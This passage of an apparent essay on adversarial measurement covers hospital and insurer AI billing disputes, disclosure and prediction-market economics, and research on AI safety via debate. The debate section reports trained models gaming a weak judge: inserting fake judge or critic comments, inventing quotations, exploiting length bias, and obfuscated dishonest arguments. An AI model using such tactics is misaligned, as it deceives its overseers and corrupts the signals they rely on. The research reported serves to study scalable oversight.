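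Developers can also train each agent against a mixture of past opponents. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* credits such methods with reducing cycling in games, and the memory in R-Diverse serves a similar purpose. These methods depend on someone having kept the old opponents and on future opponents resembling them. Natural-language questions also lack the rules that determine who wins a game, so two models can reach a stable state in which both are wrong.

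That problem calls for information from outside the pair. *LongZero* (2026) reviews earlier work that gives the solver programming tasks and checks its answers by running code. *Dr. Zero* (2026) ties its questions to a search engine. Yu and colleagues add human-written examples to R-Zero, using 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000. The setter gets up to five of these examples when it writes a question, and the solver also trains on the examples. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the average score across nine benchmarks was 53.7 with R-Zero, 55.1 with the 1% sample and 56.7 with the 5% sample. A model trained on the whole collection scored 56.0.

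Good extra data would probably raise scores even if it did nothing for stability. Better evidence of stability is that the questions stayed varied and grew no longer when the examples were included. The yard and the mill could do the equivalent by melting a small sample of loads and training both agents partly on the amount of steel recovered. Both firms would have to accept rewards that depend on accuracy, and neither has a reason to offer them alone.

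## Hospital billing codes with AI on both sides

The closest real counterpart to the yard and the mill is probably the billing dispute between US hospitals and health insurers. Their shared measure is a severity code, which determines how much an insurer pays for a hospital stay. A higher code benefits the hospital at the insurer's expense, and both sides now use AI to influence the code. Most of the evidence comes from organisations that represent one side or the other.

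### How one diagnosis changes the payment

Insurers mainly pay for a hospital stay as a package, not item by item. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) explains that each stay falls into a *diagnosis-related group* (DRG). The hospital records the main reason for the stay, such as a bowel operation, and any secondary diagnoses, such as anaemia or kidney disease. Many groups have a basic tier, a tier for stays with a complication or another illness, and a tier for stays with a major one. Insurers pay more for the higher tiers because those patients are supposed to need more care.

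Suppose a bowel operation pays $20,000 in the basic tier and $32,000 in the next. An otherwise healthy patient has the operation, and a blood test the next day shows low haemoglobin. If the hospital adds anaemia to the claim, it earns $12,000 more for the same operation.

Only the most serious secondary diagnosis affects the tier, so a second complication of the same rank adds nothing. A hospital therefore gains most from finding a complication in a patient whose claim lists none, and an insurer gains most from striking out the only one on a claim. The payment is more like the scrap mill's bonus for loads above a certain grade than the worked model, where every extra point was worth the same.

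### What each side's software does

Hospitals use two main kinds of tool. *Ambient listening* software turns a conversation between doctor and patient into a structured note. Coding software then searches the notes, laboratory results and lists of earlier problems for diagnoses that the hospital could bill. Vendors advertise the extra revenue. Wennberg and colleagues list press releases that claim a 5.1% increase at Mercyhealth, a hospital system, and a 4% rise in coding complexity at John Muir Health.

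Insurers use software to find reasons to pay less. Gale, an editor at the trade publication HealthLeaders, reports that insurers are focusing on "discordant care", where the diagnoses on claims become more severe but the treatment doesn't change. Some tools use only the information on the claim. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan (2022) describes one that calculates the appropriate level for an emergency visit from the patient's symptoms, tests and complicating conditions. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Oklahoma's *New Claims Editing Rules To Be Implemented in July 2026* (2026) announces new automatic checks on outpatient and professional claims.

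The two sides' spending is hard to compare. CNA, a news outlet, reported in March 2026 that the investment firm Menlo Ventures put hospital systems' spending on healthcare AI at about $1 billion in 2025 and insurers' at about $50 million. But in the same report, CNA wrote that one insurer, UnitedHealth, hopes to invest nearly $1.5 billion in AI in 2026, so the figures evidently count different things. Spending also doesn't measure each side's ability to game billing codes, since rejecting a diagnosis may take much less work than documenting one.

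It is not established that either side's tools learn from the other's responses. The reactions on record are decisions by people. For example, CNA reports that the finance chief of HCA Healthcare, a large hospital chain, described its AI tools as a response to growing denials and underpayment by insurers. The Oklahoma insurer's update is a set of rules with a start date, which someone could have written by hand. But both sides have the data a learning agent would need, because hospitals see which claims insurers reject and insurers see which rejections hospitals appeal.

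### The $942 million estimate

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association is a national federation of health insurers, so it has a financial interest in the dispute. In September 2026 it published an analysis of its member companies' claims, with patients' identities removed. The analysis's main estimate is that a sharp rise in patients documented as complex added $942 million to the companies' costs between 2023 and 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add*, 2026). Common Dreams' *AI Battle Between Insurers and Hospitals Jacked Up Patient Prices* reports that the share of inpatient cases billed as complex rose from 37% to 40% over that period.

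About 70% of the added cost came from secondary diagnoses that moved claims into higher-paying tiers. Digital Trends' *There’s another reason to scoff at AI* reports that this share consisted of more than 55,000 additional complex cases at about $11,800 each, or $653 million in total.

The association also compared diagnoses with treatment. At the hospitals where coding rose fastest, more bowel operations counted as complex, but Digital Trends reports that intensive care, transfusions, repeat operations and lengths of stay were similar or lower. Anaemia diagnoses rose without a matching rise in transfusions, so a smaller share of the diagnosed patients must have received one. This is good evidence that the average patient counted as complex needed less care than before. It doesn't show which diagnoses were wrong, or that $653 million paid for false ones.

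The association had published other estimates in March. The table compares them.

| Estimate | Care | Whose spending | Claims studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026: $663 million | Inpatient | Nationwide | April 2022 to March 2025 |
| March 2026: at least $1.67 billion | Outpatient | Nationwide | April 2022 to March 2025 |
| September 2026: $942 million | Inpatient | Blue Cross companies | 2023 to 2025 |

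The March figures in Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* total about $2.3 billion. Most of that is outpatient spending, so the fall to $942 million does not show that the problem shrank.

More surprisingly, the inpatient estimate for Blue Cross companies alone exceeds the earlier one for the whole country. The later analysis covers more recent claims, and TechRadar's *Hospital AI use is causing medical bills to soar* describes the later figure as the extra spending in 2024 and 2025 compared with the year before. Two years of extra spending could easily exceed one year's, but the March announcement doesn't specify how many years its $663 million covers. The estimates overlap, so adding them together would count some spending twice.

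### What counts as added cost

Wennberg and colleagues explain how they calculated added cost in the March study. They compared actual spending with what it would have been if the share of complex cases had stayed at its earlier level. Let N be the number of stays, p₀ and p₁ the old and new shares of complex cases, and C and S the average payments for a complex and a simple stay. Actual spending is

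N[p₁C + (1 − p₁)S],

and replacing p₁ with p₀ gives the spending with the old share. The difference is

added cost = N(p₁ − p₀)(C − S).

If the share of 100,000 hospital stays coded as complex rises from 50% to 55%, and each complex stay brings an extra payment of $8,000, the added cost is $40 million.

The formula counts every increase in the complex share, whatever caused it. Suppose 37 of every 100 stays are complex, and then 7.5 of the simple ones move to outpatient clinics. The complex share rises to 37/92.5, or 40%, although no hospital has changed how it codes. Inpatient spending falls because there are fewer stays, yet the formula still shows an added cost. This example produces the same rise that the association reported in September, but it doesn't show whether that many simple stays moved in three years.

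The added cost may therefore come from sicker patients, real conditions that hospitals used to overlook, false or trivial diagnoses, or a mix of these. Telling the causes apart requires evidence about patients' care.

### Anaemia after childbirth

The March study's most detailed evidence concerns anaemia after childbirth. A woman who loses a lot of blood may need a transfusion, and transfusions are easy to identify in claims. Wennberg and colleagues divided hospitals by whether the share of maternity admissions with this anaemia diagnosis had grown by more than 30%. The table gives rates per 1,000 maternity admissions.

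| Hospitals | Anaemia diagnoses, spring 2022 | Anaemia diagnoses, early 2025 | Transfusions, spring 2022 | Transfusions, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High growth | 40 | 123 | 8 | 12 |
| Others | 79 | 82 | 11 | 11 |

Wennberg and colleagues describe the transfusion rates as relatively flat, but in the high-growth hospitals the rate rose by about half while diagnoses tripled. Care there did change somewhat, but far less than the growth in diagnoses would suggest. If everyone who received a transfusion also had the diagnosis, these hospitals gave transfusions to one in five diagnosed women at first and one in ten later.

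The high-growth hospitals also started with about half as many diagnoses as the others, so some of them may have been missing real cases. If the other hospitals coded correctly and transfusions are a fair guide to how common anaemia was, the high-growth hospitals should have reported about 57 cases per 1,000 in 2022 and 89 in 2025. They reported 17 fewer than that in 2022 and 34 more in 2025. This is a rough calculation, partly because hospitals chosen for their growth are more likely to have started unusually low by chance.

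One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system where diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth had risen from 2.9% of maternity admissions to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases met established clinical criteria for the condition. This is the strongest evidence of false or unsupported diagnoses in Wennberg and colleagues' study, but the system's increase was one of the most extreme in the country, and the study doesn't report how many cases the insurer examined or which criteria it used.

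Even given this audit, the hospital could have found more women with anaemia than before while also recording it for many who didn't have it. If 20% of the diagnoses were right, the correct ones amounted to 4.7% of all maternity admissions, compared with the 2.9% given the diagnosis two years earlier.

### Replies from hospitals and others

The American Hospital Association, which represents hospitals, rejects the insurers' interpretation. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the rise in coding to an ageing population, more chronic disease, changes in coding guidelines and the move of simpler care out of hospitals. As evidence that patients are sicker, it cites a 5% increase in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024. But this index is an average calculated from the diagnosis-related groups in dispute, so it rises if hospitals code more aggressively, even if patients are no sicker.

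The move to outpatient care could raise the share of complex cases at many hospitals, but it is a weaker explanation for births, which haven't moved to outpatient clinics in large numbers. Ageing is a weaker explanation for commercially insured patients than for hospital patients in general, because most Americans over 65 have Medicare, the public insurance programme. Neither trend readily explains why the share of complex cases rose by 13.1 percentage points at the 10% of hospitals where it grew fastest and by 4.2 points at the rest.

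Private insurers have also been on the selling side of a similar measure in Medicare Advantage, where the government pays them more for sicker members and so rewards them for recording more diagnoses. The hospital association cites a 2025 estimate from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, that such coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments. Hospitals' codes may still be inaccurate, but this history shows that the direction in which a firm pushes the measure depends on whether it is paying or being paid.

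Billing software companies say their tools correct years of incomplete documentation, and they blame the payment system (LaPointe 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). HFMA (2026), a publication of the hospital finance profession, quotes an expert who attributes the March findings to better documentation. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* objects to using transfusions as a test, because coding rules allow a secondary diagnosis if doctors evaluated or monitored the condition. A woman with mild anaemia, for example, may need only a blood test and observation.

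Bot Mutiny reports that Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, thinks many of the added diagnoses are legitimate ones that hospitals used to miss, while others are clinically unimportant but still raise the payment. He also warns of an "administrative arms race" in which both sides buy expensive tools that do nothing for patients. The two agents in the worked model waste money in the same way, on pushes that cancel each other out.

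Razia Hashmi of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, is more cautious than some headlines about the insurers' work. She accepts that some of the increase may be correct coding, though she thinks inflated coding is more likely, according to Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*.

### Did AI cause the rise?

The case against AI is based largely on timing. Coding intensity rose as hospitals adopted AI, and it rose most for the sort of diagnosis that software can find in a laboratory result. The association says more than 60% of hospital systems began using AI coding tools during the rise. But hospitals were moving patients into higher tiers before they had these tools. Wennberg and colleagues cite one study that found such a rise from 2012 to 2016 and another that found one in Medicare from 2014 to 2019.

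Becker's' *BCBS study* reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association called its March findings the first public data linking hospitals' use of AI to rising costs. The association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* says the researchers reviewed hospitals where the hospital or a vendor had publicly disclosed its use of AI. However, the March paper doesn't compare these hospitals' coding with that of similar hospitals without AI. Such a comparison would need the date each hospital adopted the software, so that researchers could check whether its codes rose afterwards and by more than those of the hospitals without AI. The research on AI-written cover letters used this kind of comparison.

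Vendors' claims about the revenue their tools produce are more direct evidence that the tools raise codes, because the claims concern named hospitals that installed the tools. But vendors have an incentive to publicise their best results and credit their software with all the increase. Higher revenue could also come from accurate diagnoses.

Studies of outpatient visits face similar problems. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* summarises research by Trilliant Health on six health systems that adopted AI note-taking. The share of new-patient visits billed at high levels rose by roughly 12 to 20 percentage points between 2018 and 2024, but the researchers described the causes as "not clearly understood". Billing guidelines also changed in that period. *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher* (Olsen, 2026) reports on a PwC survey of health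 plans' opinions, in which nearly 70% ranked providers' AI tools among the top three trends raising costs.

AI may well have contributed. Bot Mutiny reports that Luke Chalker, who co-wrote the September analysis, told CNBC that AI was playing a role alongside other factors. Nobody has established how much of the $942 million AI caused.

### A shift, muddling or a fuller record?

Part of the disagreement is about what the codes are supposed to measure. If they are meant to record which conditions a patient has, adding a real but mild case of anaemia makes the record more accurate. If they are meant to measure how much care the patient needs, the hospital can make the code less accurate by adding the same true diagnosis, because it can put someone who needs little extra care in the same tier as someone who needs a transfusion.

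This distinction explains how both sides can be partly right. Suppose hospitals used to record only serious anaemia on claims, and each case cost $10,000 extra to treat. Software then finds an equal number of mild cases that cost nothing extra. All the diagnoses are true, but the average extra cost falls to $5,000. An insurer that still pays an extra $10,000 per case is paying twice the extra cost of care.

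In the available figures, the rise in reported anaemia was very uneven across hospitals. The high-growth hospitals went from reporting fewer cases than the others to reporting more. Their transfusion rate was still close to the others' in 2025, so the new gap in diagnoses probably reflects differences in coding more than differences in patients.

This muddles the codes, because a high code may indicate either a sick patient or a hospital that is good at finding billable conditions. But the codes were probably muddled before the rise as well. Poor documentation could have made a hospital's patients look healthier than they were, and good software might have corrected this. The evidence suggests that records became more complete in some places and less reliable in others, but it doesn't establish which effect was larger nationally.

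Muddling could also be temporary if it comes from uneven adoption. Wennberg and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of 43 non-profit hospital systems in which 45% were testing or fully using autonomous coding. As with applicants' writing tools, differences between hospitals are largest when about half of them have the advantage. If every hospital used equally effective software, more of the inflation would be a shift, unless so many stays reached the highest tier that the codes pooled.

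### Why cutting every high code backfires

Insurers can respond by *downcoding*, or paying a claim as if it had a lower code. The American Hospital Association says some insurers do this automatically for higher-level care without reading the medical record. Hospitals must then appeal to recover the money, and insurers often reverse their decisions. Chalker told CNBC that a qualified clinician always reviews clinical denials at Blue Cross Blue Shield companies. The two statements may concern different things, since a lower payment isn't necessarily a clinical denial.

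The simplest form of downcoding would reduce every high payment by the average amount of code inflation. In an invented example, two hospitals each treat 40 complex patients, and the insurer pays an extra $10,000 for each complex code. One hospital codes accurately and reports 40, while the other reports 60. The insurer knows that only 80 of the 100 codes are right, but not which ones, so it cuts the extra payment by 20% to $8,000.

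| | Complex codes | Extra payment before the cut | After the cut | Correct amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate hospital | 40 | $400,000 | $320,000 | $400,000 |
| Inflating hospital | 60 | $600,000 | $480,000 | $400,000 |

The insurer now pays the right total, but the accurate hospital gets $80,000 too little and the inflating one still gets $80,000 too much. The mill has the same problem when it subtracts the average inflation from the grades of yards that differ in skill.

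The accurate hospital now has a reason to copy its rival, because reporting 60 complex cases would raise its extra payment from $320,000 to $480,000. Once the insurer noticed that only 80 of 120 codes were right, it would cut the payment per code to $6,667. Each hospital would then receive the correct amount, $400,000, but a hospital that returned to honest coding would get only $267,000. As in signal jamming, correcting for expected inflation underpays anyone who doesn't inflate.

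If the insurer updates the cut every year, it is in effect dividing a fixed $800,000 between the hospitals in proportion to their complex codes. Each extra complex code increases that hospital's share and reduces what the others receive. With hundreds of hospitals, one hospital's codes hardly affect the size of the cut, so a hospital that inflates its codes keeps almost all the benefit.

The automatic programmes the hospital association describes are narrower than a flat cut because they target certain claims. They create the same problem wherever the software can't distinguish supported codes from unsupported ones. Appeals can help the accurate hospital, because it has records to support its codes. If an appeal cost $500 and always succeeded for a genuine case, the hospital could recover its missing $80,000 by spending $20,000 on appeals. But if an appeal cost more than the $2,000 at stake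 in each claim, the hospital would do better to accept the cut. The inflating hospital could also win appeals for its 40 genuine cases.

Auditing individual records could separate the hospitals more reliably, but it would cost more per case. Insurers might instead look in the claim for a sign of genuine illness that costs little to check, such as a transfusion for anaemia. If they paid the higher rate only when that sign was present, hospitals would lose money on real cases they treated in other ways, and would have a reason to give unnecessary transfusions.

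## When opposition makes a measure more accurate

When a hospital appeals against a lower payment, it sends the patient's records, which the insurer can check. In the worked model of the yard and the mill, nothing can be checked, and each side just moves the grade. If each side could instead show or withhold true evidence but not invent any, the reader could learn more from their opposition than from either side alone.

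### Facts that one side wants to hide

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies parties who try to influence a decision by disclosing verifiable information. Suppose a naive judge in the scrap trade starts every load at a grade of 5 and changes the grade only when somebody produces evidence. A certificate for high-grade alloy adds 2, and a photograph of rust under the top layer subtracts 3. The yard and the mill both know which facts are true of a load and can prove them. The last three columns show the grade.

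| Alloy in the load? | Rust underneath? | True quality | Only the yard gives evidence | Only the mill does | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Yes | No | 7 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| No | Yes | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 |

If only the yard gives evidence, a load of quality 2 gets the same grade as one of quality 5. When both sides give evidence, each fact helps one of them, so that side always discloses it, and the judge gets every grade right without having to consider anyone's motives.

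A shrewder judge might not need the mill. If a yard with a clean load can prove it with a photograph, the judge can assume that any yard that doesn't send one is hiding rust, so every yard with a clean load will send one. This works only if the judge knows what the yard could have shown. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and what the parties want. Otherwise competition isn't generally enough, although it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Adding a haulier whose bonus depends on the grade, for instance, wouldn't help, because the haulier would hide the same rust as the yard.

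Opposition makes a measure more accurate only if the side that benefits from a fact can also obtain it. If only the yard can see the bottom of the load, the mill can't show the judge any rust there, even though it would benefit from doing so.

### Why partisans may search harder

Finding evidence takes effort, and a decision-maker often can't see how hard an investigator has looked. In *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999), the decision-maker therefore pays investigators according to the decision that follows. Paying them this way makes it hard to motivate a neutral investigator to look for evidence on both sides.

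Suppose one search looks for reasons to raise a grade and another for reasons to lower it. Each costs €50 and succeeds half the time. Evidence for one side moves the grade by one step, and evidence for both sides cancels out. If a neutral investigator gets a bonus whenever the grade changes, one search gives a 50% chance of earning it. Two searches also give a 50% chance, because the grade changes only if exactly one of them succeeds, so the second search costs €50 and does not improve the chance of a bonus. A bonus for leaving the grade alone is worse, because the investigator can earn it without searching. With a bonus for changing the grade, an investigator who found evidence on both sides would also be tempted to hide the evidence for one side.

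Now suppose there are two advocates. One gains €120 if the grade rises a step and loses €120 if it falls a step, and the other has the opposite incentives. Each advocate's search has a 50% chance of moving the result one step in that advocate's favour, whatever the other finds. A search is worth €60 on average and costs €50, so both search. The yard and the mill already have incentives like these, because the grade sets the price.

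The argument depends on how the decision-maker can pay. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, point out that Dewatripont and Tirole assume the decision-maker can commit to payments based on the outcome. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to payments based on the information provided, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

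### A manipulator who improves a price

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and observers treat the price as a forecast. Someone who wants to mislead observers can push the price up by buying contracts for more than they are worth. But other traders can profit by selling those contracts, which brings the price back down.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, model a manipulator who wants the price to be near a target that other traders are unsure of. The average target has no effect on prices, since traders expect a push of that size and allow for it. But greater uncertainty about the target can make prices more accurate on average.

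The reason is easiest to see in a textbook version of the model they adapted, which Albert Kyle introduced in 1985. N informed traders know what an asset is worth. Other people place random orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total. Let σ_v be the standard deviation of the asset's value and σ_u that of the random orders. In equilibrium,

share of the variance in value that the price explains = N/(N + 1)

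expected profit of each informed trader = σ_vσ_u / ((N + 1)√N).

Random orders don't affect the first formula, because informed traders place larger orders when there is more noise to hide them. But the noise does increase their profits, which attracts more of them. Suppose that σ_v and σ_u are both 1, and that it costs 0.17 to become informed. Two informed traders would earn 0.24 each and three would earn only 0.14 each, so two enter, and the price explains two thirds of the variance. If a manipulator with an unpredictable target then doubles σ_u, four informed traders would earn 0.20 each and five would earn only 0.15 each, so four enter. The manipulator's losses in effect pay for the extra research, and the price now explains four fifths of the variance.

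This requires informed traders who are willing and able to bet against the manipulator. An earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), assumes that traders are risk-neutral, so a large bet doesn't deter them if it is profitable on average. Traders must also suspect that somebody may be manipulating the price.

In *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says two laboratory experiments confirmed the theory's predictions. In one, described in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues had uninformed observers forecast an asset's value from its market price, and then gave some traders a stake in what the observers forecast. These traders tried to manipulate the price, but the observers' forecasts were no less accurate. This is evidence that markets can resist manipulation, but not that manipulators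 make them more accurate.

In contrast, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that manipulators with enough money could destroy the information in prices and mislead the people forecasting from them. Whether other traders can correct manipulated prices therefore seems to depend on how much money those traders have.

A prediction market also has an advantage over the price benchmarks discussed earlier. Its contracts eventually pay out according to what happened, so a trader who corrects the price makes money. A contract that settles on a benchmark pays according to the benchmark, even if somebody has manipulated it.

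### Two models and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using opposition to train AI systems on questions that people can't easily judge. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the judge's verdict is the shared measure. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that agents would learn to win by being honest.

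Early tests gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge couldn't read. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, compared with 48% without one. For human judges, the figures were 88% and 60%. Optimising the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

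*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image understanding. It compared debate with *consultancy*, where a single AI tries to convince the judge of an answer that may be right or wrong. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. But when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge to draw on, debate didn't consistently beat the judge answering alone.

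This fits Milgrom and Roberts's account. When the judge can't see the story, the debaters can reveal passages from it, and each has a reason to find the ones its opponent left out. Debaters can add only reasoning when the judge sees the same material they do, as in the coding and logic problems that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In that study, debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference.

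### Training debaters to win

Models trained to win debates could become better at exposing mistakes or better at fooling the judge. A debater's win rate doesn't distinguish between these, because two copies of the same model that debate each other and take each side equally often will each win half the time, however often the judge is right. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) therefore measures win rates and judge accuracy separately.

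In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a model to debate questions about stories the judge couldn't read. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says debate was the only method they tested that showed a significant improvement of this kind.

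*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test. A model called Alice solves a mathematics problem, and a critic called Bob argues that her solution is wrong. A weaker model judges whether her final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining share. Alice and Bob are the same model in different roles, so training improves both, while the judge never changes. In the baseline, Alice faces the judge without Bob.

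Without a critic, Alice's rewards kept rising while her answers got worse. She learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the correlation between verdicts and correct answers stayed steady for much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when she trained on the correct answers directly.

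The gain of two percentage points is small. It matters more that accuracy didn't collapse after its peak, because a developer without correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues also let earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob play each other, as in the Red Queen tests. Both improved at first and then levelled off, with no clear sign of circling.

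But the researchers had to limit the length of Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew long and Bob won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, Bob learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and her answers more accurate, although she too began to use capital letters and accusations.

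Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by another group in which Alice's counterpart produced more accurate solutions while the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. Training debaters can therefore improve the answers while making the judge's verdicts less reliable. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants only a better problem-solver, but it makes the measure worse for anyone who relies on the verdicts.

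It is also unclear how much the opponent needs to learn. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and choosing those that did best with the judge. On coding problems, choosing solutions this way made them less accurate, but adding a critic prevented the drop. Choosing the strongest critiques as well made no measurable difference. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a critic that didn't train alongside Alice performed the same as the baseline or worse. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main tests and may not have applied enough pressure for a stronger critic to matter.

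### Human judges and rhetoric

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about their topic. People who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct, while those who questioned a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The groups finished only nine percentage points apart, which could be chance with roughly a hundred people in each. Combining several people's verdicts and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

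Language models did less well as judges. With no beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. The small model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, about chance level.

Human judges have weaknesses too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories and chose the culprit. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated emphasis on early information. This shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether it was right or wrong. There was too little data to confirm an effect for any one technique. The researchers had also kept only speeches that swayed at least one AI judge.

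Rhetoric of this kind pushes the verdict towards the debater who uses it. If both debaters used it equally well, the effects might cancel, as they do for two equally matched agents in the worked model, but Liu and colleagues always gave it to only one side. Competing rhetoric could also distract the judge from the evidence, which would make the verdicts noisier even if they favoured neither side.

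### Arguments that cost too much to check

A more fundamental problem with debate is that a dishonest debater can make an argument that certainly contains an error nobody can find.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) first describes how debate should work. One AI submits a long computer program and another criticises it. They narrow their disagreement to one function, then one line, and finally to which version of a software library is installed. A human can check the version without reading the whole program.

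Now suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims of each that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob has to pick which one, and he has a one in ten chance of being right. Alice then divides the range he picked into ten smaller ranges, and they repeat the process. After three rounds, the chance that Bob has picked the range containing the factor every time is one in a thousand, so Alice usually wins even though both of them know she is wrong.

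In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He gives probabilities for Alice's claims, and Alice has to find a mistake in them:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim at issue is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into smaller ones, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice picks one of the smaller claims to examine next and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
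4. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for a human to judge.

Alice gains if Bob's estimates are wrong in the direction she predicted, and Bob loses the same amount. In the prime number example, Bob can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to contain it. Each of Alice's claims then has a 90% chance of being true. If she picks one at random and says Bob's figure is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time. Her average gain is zero, so she can't profit from a flaw that neither she nor Bob can find.

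But Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument. If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true and they all are, Bob can reject it by being only slightly too pessimistic about each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*. If each supporting claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, where ρ is preferably small. An argument that needs all ten claims has ρ = 10. If two thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion depends on the majority, ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

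Honest Alice must also be able to answer every claim in her own argument, and the human must judge the last one correctly. Under these assumptions, she can guarantee herself an average payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

where d is the number of times the argument is broken down. With d = 3, this is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10. The reward for honesty can thus become very faint.

Bob may also have to do a lot of work. In the proof, the upper limit on the effort he needs to match a dishonest Alice grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. Bob may need much less effort in practice, but the guarantee is useful mainly when each step has few claims. The theorem also concerns equilibrium, which two learning agents may not reach. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the paper in July 2026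 to correct an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

The human's share of the work may be much smaller. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how many bits of a debate a judge must inspect to reach the right answer, and finds that very few can be enough. If the answer depends on all n pieces of the input, the minimum grows at least in proportion to log n, so raising n from a thousand to a million might only double it.

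### Conditions for useful opposition

Opposition improves a measure most reliably when the parties can check each other's evidence, refuting a false claim is easier than inventing one, the two sides have comparable resources, and whoever reads the measure gains nothing from either result. The table compares several cases from this and earlier sections.

| Case | Checkable evidence? | Refuting cheaper than inventing? | Comparable resources? | Reader with no stake? |
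|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to a judge | Yes | Yes, nobody can invent facts | Both sides can prove the facts | Yes |
| Prediction market | Yes, once the event is decided | Correcting the price earns money | Not if the manipulator is rich enough | Usually |
| AI debate on mathematics | Yes, but a weak judge may miss errors | Only with limits on the critic | Yes, the same model plays both sides | Yes |
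| AI-written tool descriptions | Not before buying | No, and nobody gained directly by exposing a rival | Yes, within each market | The buyer wanted a tool that worked |
| Hospital billing codes | Partly, in patients' records | Often not, since audits and appeals are costly | Unclear | No, the insurer pays the bill |
| Scrap grade set by the mill | Yes, by melting the load | No | Varies | No |

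## Repairing a measure that both sides push

When the yard and the mill can't cheaply check each other's claims, they can still change how the grade affects the payment, who inspects the loads and how the grade is calculated. Both agents will adapt to any change, so a remedy should be judged by how well it works after they have adapted. Suppose a trade association writes the contract. Unlike the mill, it gains nothing from low grades and wants each payment to match the load's true quality.

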